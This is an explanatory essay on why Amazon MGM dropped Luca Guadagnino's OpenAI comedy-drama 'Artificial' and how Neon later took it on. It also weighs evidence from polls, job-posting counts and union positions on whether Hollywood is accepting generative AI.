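Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, was already in talks to make *Artificial* for Amazon MGM in June 2025, according to Hypebeast's *Luca Guadagnino Expected to Direct New AI Drama 'Artificial'*. The film is a comic drama about OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and centres on the days in November 2023 when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then took him back. Andrew Garfield plays Altman. The film cost about $40 million.

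In February 2026, while Guadagnino's film was still unfinished, Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Gil (2026), in *Amazon MGM Studios Backs Out of Sam Altman Biopic*, gives the terms. Amazon would put in $15 billion at first and another $35 billion if certain conditions were met. Amazon Web Services would also become the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, one of OpenAI's products. The investment gave Amazon a stake of roughly 5 percent, according to Faber (2026), in *What Does AI Creep Mean for Hollywood?*

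On 19 June the press reported that Amazon would not release *Artificial*. The film was in post-production and had reportedly had test screenings, according to *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino's Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* (Knapp, 2026). An Amazon spokesperson praised Guadagnino and said the company believed another studio would do a better job of releasing the film, but did not explain why. Amazon also said the decision had nothing to do with the film's subject or its portrayal of Altman, according to a TheWrap report relayed by the celebrity news site AceShowbiz.

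### Did the OpenAI deal cause it?

The journalists Cheng and Loving (2026) predicted the same day, in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, that many people in Hollywood would suspect as much. They called it the starkest example yet of a technology company putting business interests ahead of creative freedom. In August, Faber did not think the explanation "remotely far-fetched".

Amazon had a motive to drop the film. Its budget was less than a tenth of one percent of the planned investment, so even a small risk of annoying OpenAI could have outweighed anything *Artificial* might earn. Altman also knew Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and attended his wedding in 2025, according to Gil, who cites *Variety*. But no published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI asked Amazon to drop the film, or that Amazon's film executives discussed the investment when they made the decision. Gil calls any connection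 unclear.

The timing is ambiguous too. Amazon made the decision about four months after the OpenAI deal. The News International's *Lucas Guadagnino breaks silence on Amazon axing his AI movie* (2026) puts the gap at just a few days, which would look very suspicious. If the deal alone had made the film unacceptable, Amazon could have acted in February. But executives might not have known how harsh the film would be until they saw it nearly finished.

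A source told the newsletter Puck that the film had turned out much darker than the script and Guadagnino's original pitch. That could have put Amazon off for ordinary commercial reasons, since a studio that expects a comedy may not know how to sell a bleak film. *Variety*'s sources said audiences would find Altman and Elon Musk the least likable characters. If the darkness did put Amazon off, the portrayal of Altman, the main character, probably played a part.

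Other buyers' reactions give the commercial explanation some support. Netflix, Focus Features and A24 reportedly turned the film down, though none had Amazon's stake in OpenAI. They may have doubted that the film would make money, or they may have had other reasons to avoid a fight with a powerful technology company.

By then Amazon had already spent most or all of the $40 million, so the remaining financial question was whether a release would earn more than the cost of marketing it. A studio that expected it not to could abandon an expensive film without any pressure from an investor. Amazon's internal forecasts and the date of its decision would help show whether it acted for this reason or to protect the OpenAI deal, but it has published neither.

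### Guadagnino's response

In late June, while his agents were still looking for a buyer, Guadagnino said on Italian television that he couldn't say much. He described such decisions as "industrial policies that are certainly not new" and gave the example of *The Reagans*, a miniseries about the former president that CBS dropped in 2003 after a political backlash. He said the problem was the people who control AI, not AI itself. Faber also quotes his remark, reported by *The Hollywood Reporter*, about the "rise of this small oligarchy that wields truly radical control".

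His example suggests that this problem predates AI, because CBS dropped *The Reagans* long before any studio had a stake in an AI company. Faber goes back further, to the newspaper owner William Randolph Hearst, who tried to suppress *Citizen Kane*. The difference now, in Faber's view, is that the companies with influence over the studios also have a stake in the tools for making films. Amazon, for example, owns a studio, a cloud business, Project Nara and a share of OpenAI.

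Faber worries that studios will stop making films that criticise technology companies. So far there is little evidence of a wider pattern. Planned films about Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have apparently stalled, but Faber acknowledges that the reasons are unknown. Aaron Sorkin's new film about Mark Zuckerberg was still going ahead. But if writers stop proposing such films to Amazon, outsiders will have no cancelled productions to count as evidence.

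### The film finds another distributor

On 30 June, eleven days after the news broke, the independent distributor Neon announced that it had bought the worldwide rights to *Artificial* from Amazon MGM. Celluloid Junkie published the press release as *Neon Secures Worldwide Rights to Luca Guadagnino's Highly Anticipated "Artificial"* (2026). Neon had won a bidding process and planned to enter the film for that season's Oscars, according to AP's *OpenAI film Artificial dropped by Amazon finds a new home with Neon* (2026).

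Reports conflict on the price. Dark Horizons' *NEON Acquires Guadagnino's AI-Themed "Artificial"* reported an offer of more than $20 million. A week later, the site's *More Details On NEON's "Artificial" Deal* repeated a Page Six claim that Neon had guaranteed no money. Amazon may therefore have recovered about half of what it spent, or nothing up front.

*Artificial* had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on Monday 5 October, according to Ryan's *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (2026). The film is unflattering to its subject. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn't pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI's origins* (2026) describes Garfield's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. Cheshire's *NYFF 2026* (2026) sums up the film as "Brilliant. And scary."

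Neon will open *Artificial* in American cinemas on Christmas Day and more widely on 6 January (Heath, 2026, *New 'Artificial' trailer*). British and Irish audiences can see it from 22 January (Hibbs, 2026, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date*). Amazon had planned to release it in late 2026 or early 2027, depending on the source, so its decision hardly delayed the film.

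*Artificial* was not an AI production, and Amazon broke none of Albert Cheng's assurances by dropping it, but the case shows how much those assurances leave out. Guadagnino seems to have had considerable control over daily creative choices, since his film ended up darker than the one he had pitched. That control gave him no power over whether Amazon would release it.

Amazon did let another company have the film, but a film with a well-known director and a famous cast could attract other companies. The makers of a short animated series might find it much harder to interest another company, especially if they had built the series on Project Nara, which only Amazon and the fund's creators can use. Amazon has not published the terms of its agreements with those creators. A clause allowing them to buy back an unreleased series at a fixed price and finish it with other tools would give them some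 of the protection that film writers already have for unproduced scripts.

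## Filmmakers and commentators on whether Hollywood is accepting AI

Between March and August 2026, several news outlets reported that Hollywood was becoming more accepting of AI. The claim matters for Amazon, which needs directors, animators and actors to use its tools or at least work alongside them.

The reports tend not to distinguish between three groups. Some people accept AI, meaning they think it is all right to use, perhaps on certain conditions. Others expect it to spread whatever anyone does, though they may hate the idea. A third group can't refuse it because an employer requires it or they need the money. An effects artist who uses AI could belong to any of these groups, so a count of users would not show how many people accept it.

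### The reports of cautious adoption

In March Axios wrote that the entertainment industry had moved "from resistance to experimentation, and now selective adoption". Its evidence included Netflix's deal to buy an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck, and an AI avatar of the television host Andy Cohen on the streaming service Peacock. It quoted only three people on AI. One was the director Steven Spielberg, and the other two were Amazon executives with tools to promote, Albert Cheng and Raf Soltanovich, who oversees technology for Prime Video and the studio. Soltanovich said that "forward-thinking creators are really leaning in" but named none. Axios concluded that universal fear had turned into curiosity, but comments from these three people are weak evidence for that.

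In June, Snow (2026) made a fuller case that opposition to AI was easing, in *Hollywood's AI war cools off*, an article for the business site Quartz. The actor Sandra Bullock had told colleagues at an industry summit to "lean into" AI, advice that Snow thought sounded more like common sense than betrayal. Actors also had new ways to protect themselves. YouTube had opened its tool for finding deepfakes to any actor, and Matthew McConaughey had applied for trademarks on his image and voice. Affleck's company, InterPositive, made software for repairing lighting and filling in missing shots, which Snow considered useful and uncontroversial.

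Snow also pointed out that the WGA had put health care ahead of AI in its 2026 talks, but that choice does not necessarily mean writers have accepted AI. Snow's article leaves out the actors' talks that spring, in which AI was a main issue.

The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, published that summer, has the most evidence about spending on AI. Netflix paid almost $600 million for InterPositive and said it had used AI on about 300 titles in 2026 alone. Google DeepMind invested about $75 million in the independent studio A24 as part of a research partnership. The Standard's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI*, an AFP report, adds that the studio Lionsgate took a stake in Runway, which makes a video generator used in *House of David*.

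These deals are good evidence that companies want AI, but weak evidence of what the people who work for them think. A24 would count as an adopter, yet Kane Parsons, who directed its hit film *Backrooms*, told an interviewer that he would make AI "disappear" if he could.

In 2025, the BBC's *AI was enemy No. 1 during Hollywood strikes* had already described how AI went from an issue in the strikes to a tool used in Oscar-winning films. It also reported that more than 400 Hollywood figures had signed an open letter to the Trump administration while Google and OpenAI were seeking permission to train AI on copyrighted films. The actor Natasha Lyonne led the signatories, although she had helped develop an AI company, Moonvalley. When she announced an "ethical" film made partly with AI, many people attacked her online. She evidently accepts some kinds of AI and opposes others, so it would be misleading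 to put her on either side.

### The conditions

At the SXSW festival, Spielberg said, "I am not for AI if it replaces a creative individual." He added that he saw its value "in many disciplines". His objection clearly covers replacing writers and leading actors, but it may not cover replacing extras or set builders. He might well accept *Moses*, which has a real star and hundreds of generated courtiers.

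IATSE, the film crews' union, took a stricter position in 2023, embracing AI as a tool for its members so long as none of them lose their jobs, according to Duke University's *AI & the Film Industry*. Amazon has never promised that no members will lose their jobs.

Alexandra Shannon of Creative Artists Agency, which represents many stars, told The Economist that clients who had been worried in 2023 were now excited, provided they got "consent, controls and compensation". Those terms help stars more than stunt performers, who have less power to refuse. The agency also has a financial interest in its clients accepting AI, since agents usually earn a percentage of their clients' deals.

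The producer Kathleen Kennedy spent months quietly bringing together Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and technology people. Rushfield (2026), who took part, writes in *First Look* that the group published a framework in August that favours AI under human control. Albert Cheng already says that people drive the process at Amazon, so a studio could endorse the principle without changing much, but it would be harder to settle which humans have control.

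Other filmmakers have accepted some uses of AI in their own work. Martin Scorsese backed an image-generation start-up and used its software for storyboards, according to *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026). Steven Soderbergh put AI-generated video alongside archive material in his documentary *John Lennon: The Last Interview*. In November the producer Cary Woods cited Soderbergh's film as an example of AI serving a particular purpose in a human-directed project (*Hollywood's AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, 2026). Woods considers artists' worries about ownership, pay and consent legitimate but thinks rejecting the technology outright would be wrong.

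George Lucas welcomes AI without conditions because it makes films easier to make, and he compared rejecting it to choosing a horse and buggy over a car. His remark that "There's nothing you can do about it" is a prediction that people who dread AI can also make. Vanity Fair's *the elephant in the room* (2025) describes a dinner with the director Timur Bekmambetov where the guests discussed how far AI would destroy Hollywood or move it forward. They all agreed only that it "isn't going back in the bottle".

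Christopher Nolan, the president of the Directors Guild, disagrees with much of this. He called AI a Trojan horse and told people to be sceptical of its promoters' motives. *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'* (Lindsay, 2026) reports that he also praised the practical ingenuity of Parsons and another young director, Curry Barker.

### Amazon's three partners

In February, Reuters named Robert Stromberg, Kunal Nayyar and Colin Brady as Amazon's partners. They should be able to say whether Amazon's tools give creators control, but no public comments from them about using the tools have been found. They may have spoken at private events or on social media, and companies often ask people who test unfinished software not to discuss it.

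Their silence leaves few independent accounts. Jon Erwin defends AI and refuses to replace actors with it, but he sells AI production services. Gutierrez praised Amazon's tools on stage and left its programme two days later. Soltanovich described creators as enthusiastic but did not name them, so nobody can ask them what they disliked. Amazon therefore cannot yet point to a named filmmaker who has used its platform, has no financial interest in promoting it, and has said publicly that it left the important decisions to the filmmaker.

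### Counting the vacancies

In late June 2026 the Los Angeles Times examined how many of the jobs advertised by major studios were related to AI. It used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to build a program that collected postings from the websites of Disney, Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros., Sony, Netflix and Amazon MGM, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed. Almost 30 of about 250 vacancies, or roughly 12 percent, were related to AI.

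Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* quotes the newspaper's wording, "likely connected to AI", which suggests that classifying some postings took judgement. The jobs varied widely. Disney had three openings in "content security", which included guarding against piracy. Skywalker Sound, a Disney company, seemed to want people to build AI models that could transfer one speaker's tone and pitch to other material. Netflix advertised for a "Manager, Generative Workflows", a position that had not existed a year earlier. If the count included Disney's three security jobs, the share would still be about one in ten without them.

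Disney, Netflix and Amazon advertised for AI staff for creative work such as effects, animation and dubbing. The other four studios' advertisements were more about marketing, distribution and audience research. Amazon sought a senior executive "to drive AI-tool adoption across production", as well as people to automate operations and classify content with language models. Use of the tools would go up whether that executive persuaded crews that they were good or simply required crews to use them.

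The count is decent evidence that the big studios were hiring for AI that month. Semafor's *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest* cited it as suggesting that the industry was increasingly incorporating the technology, but one count can't show an increase. It also can't show what share of studio work involves AI, because companies advertise mostly where they are growing or replacing people. Suppose, using invented figures, that a studio has 5,000 employees, 50 of them in AI, and advertises 20 jobs, four of them in AI. AI would make up 20 percent of its vacancies but 1 percent of its staff.

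Studios also don't usually hire extras, stunt performers or most film crews through their corporate job pages, and outside companies do much of the effects work. The count therefore leaves out most of the workers in the dispute. None of the advertised jobs was for creating AI scripts or AI actors. That is mildly reassuring, although a studio could buy a synthetic performer from a company like Particle6 without advertising a job.

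### The charge of hypocrisy

Commentators accused the studios of rejecting AI in public while adopting it. Yoland Yan, a co-founder of ComfyUI, which makes software for combining AI tools, said that many studios were recruiting for AI but "never talk about it in public". Some people in Hollywood compared AI to cosmetic surgery, which everyone knows about but few admit to. Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment, told The Economist that many studios follow a "don't ask, don't tell" approach.

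The accusation that Hollywood hides its use of generative AI was at least a year old. Slashdot's *Hollywood Already Uses Generative AI (And Is Hiding It)* summarised a June 2025 *New York Magazine* article, which reported that nearly 100 AI studios operated in Hollywood and that every major studio was said to be experimenting with AI.

Part of the charge is unfair. Disney does not contradict itself if it hires researchers to develop AI for Pixar and also objects when an AI company copies its characters without permission. *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood* (Bahamonde, 2026) has a headline accusing the industry of adopting AI in secret, but the evidence came from public job advertisements. The studios also discuss their AI use with the unions at twice-yearly meetings. According to TechFeed, the studios maintain that they have not yet used AI to replace humans completely, and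 the unions have no evidence that studios are generating performances with it.

The charge is more persuasive about individual films, because viewers and most workers don't attend those meetings. Filmmakers have a clear reason to be vague about using AI. Many people were furious when the editor of *The Brutalist* revealed that the production had used it to adjust two actors' Hungarian accents. In 2026 an early reviewer suspected AI in the comedy *Stop! That! Train!*, whose effects credits included a company called Acme AI. The director, Adam Shankman, replied that the film had "ZERO shots conceived by AI", which doesn't rule out using AI to finish shots that a person conceived.

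Critics can hardly accuse Amazon of pretending to oppose AI. It openly announced its AI Studio, its fund and its three animated series, and TechFeed describes it as the most aggressive of the studios in adopting the technology. Critics can, however, accuse Amazon of promising creators too much control.

Hannan suggests an AI rating for films, alongside the existing age ratings, with different levels for automating repetitive tasks and for generating whole sequences. The rating would make AI use harder to hide and let researchers compare what audiences tell pollsters with the tickets they buy.

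### What audiences tell pollsters

The opposing view is that resistance never eased but moved from the picket lines to audiences, animators and individual refusals. The claim about audiences is the easiest to test. Hannan reports two general surveys but doesn't give their sample sizes. Two more surveys, both of young people, appeared in autumn 2026.

The first set of figures comes from the *Teens and Screens* report by the Center for Scholars & Storytellers at UCLA. Nordqvist's *Young audiences favor new actors over influencers in UCLA survey* (2026) reports that it covered about 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 24, whose gender and racial makeup broadly matched the census. The research firm NRG gathered the second set for *Hollywood Is in Love With AI* (2026), an article by TheWrap journalist Roger Cheng. The Russian film site Фильм Про summarises NRG's results in *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*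 (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Main results on AI |
|---|---|---|
| iHeartMedia | General survey | 75% do not want AI in their media |
| YouGov | People in the UK | 48% find its use in filmmaking acceptable, 39% unacceptable |
| UCLA centre | Americans aged 10 to 24 | 44.2% of those aged 10 to 13 find AI fascinating; opinions sour with age |
| NRG | Generation Z, with older groups for comparison | Nearly two thirds reject AI main characters; 39% have some interest in films with AI elements |

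Much of the disagreement comes from the questions asked. Somebody can dislike "AI in media" and still not mind software that removes a wire from a stunt. In the YouGov poll, majorities accepted AI for visual effects and for dubbing films into other languages, but far fewer people accepted it for creating new characters or replacing actors. These results suggest that the public would accept the enlarged armies in *House of David* more readily than Tilly Norwood.

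The answers about dubbing also show why audiences' views can't be taken as workers' views. Most respondents accepted AI dubbing, which had made voice actors furious with Amazon a few months before the February announcement. Viewers may think of getting more foreign films in their own language rather than the lost jobs that concern voice actors.

The UCLA figures measure feelings towards AI in general, not just its use in film. Stevenson (2026), in *How are young people redefining modern filmmaking?*, writes that 27.4 percent of 19-year-olds answered "Doom". If that means people aged exactly 19, the figure is probably based on about 100 people. Cobb (2026), in *YouTube Is the Top Storytelling Platform for Gen Z and Gen Alpha*, also reports that older respondents generally had worse opinions of AI. The survey compares people of different ages at one time, so it doesn't show that today's enthusiastic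 12-year-olds will change their minds.

Young people are not uniformly hostile to AI in films. NRG found that 39 percent of Generation Z were interested, a higher share than in either of the two generations before it, although Kevin Tran of NRG described its members as more wary than not. TechRadar's *Hollywood is betting big on AI movies* describes audiences as turning against AI films, but these results can't show that, because none of them repeats the same question at a later date.

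Viewers can react strongly to AI in films. In August Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, noticed something wrong with an animated scene in Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* and found it "really off-putting". Roth admitted using generative AI in some scenes, and people attacked him on social media. Such complaints come only from viewers who notice AI, or think they do, so they don't show how many others enjoyed the scene. Ticket sales would be a better test, and *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, an AI science fiction film, was due to open in American cinemas on 4 December.

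### Has the opposition moved?

Opposition continued outside the unions in 2026. In January more than 700 actors and other creative workers backed the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign. Gutierrez withdrew in May after artists and fans protested. In October Nicolas Cage said he had not signed Amazon's AI waiver. This appears to be the only public refusal by a named actor that autumn that directly concerned Amazon. Nolan, Parsons, Roth's critics and the poll respondents were talking about AI more generally.

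The unions kept fighting the use of AI. The actors' union spent the spring trying to make synthetic performers as expensive as people, and it won a stricter test for using them. Opposition seems to have spread to more groups, while the unions pursued it through bargaining instead of a strike. The lack of pickets is weak evidence that Hollywood accepts AI, since so many union members were already short of work.

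Reports that Hollywood is adopting AI are right about the studios and a number of famous directors, most of whom accept it with conditions, but they are much less convincing about ordinary film workers. No known survey from 2025 or 2026 asked a representative sample of entertainment workers whether they accept AI, and neither the ratification votes nor interviews with a dozen artists can substitute for one.

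There is better evidence that some workers can't easily refuse to use AI. Animators have no contractual right to refuse. Directors get only advance notice, which The A.V. Club's *AI has already proven it won't save the movies* describes as learning "if they'll be forced to use AI". That notice lets a director turn down the film, but this is easier for Nolan than for someone who hasn't worked for a year.

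Unemployment has pushed other people towards AI. *As Hollywood jobs dry up, workers are quietly training AI models* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that writers, editors and executives have taken jobs training AI systems just to make ends meet, although the pay is unstable and the work chaotic. A survey that asked only whether they worked with AI would count them as adopters. To measure acceptance, it would also have to ask whether they would still do the work if they could find a job in film.
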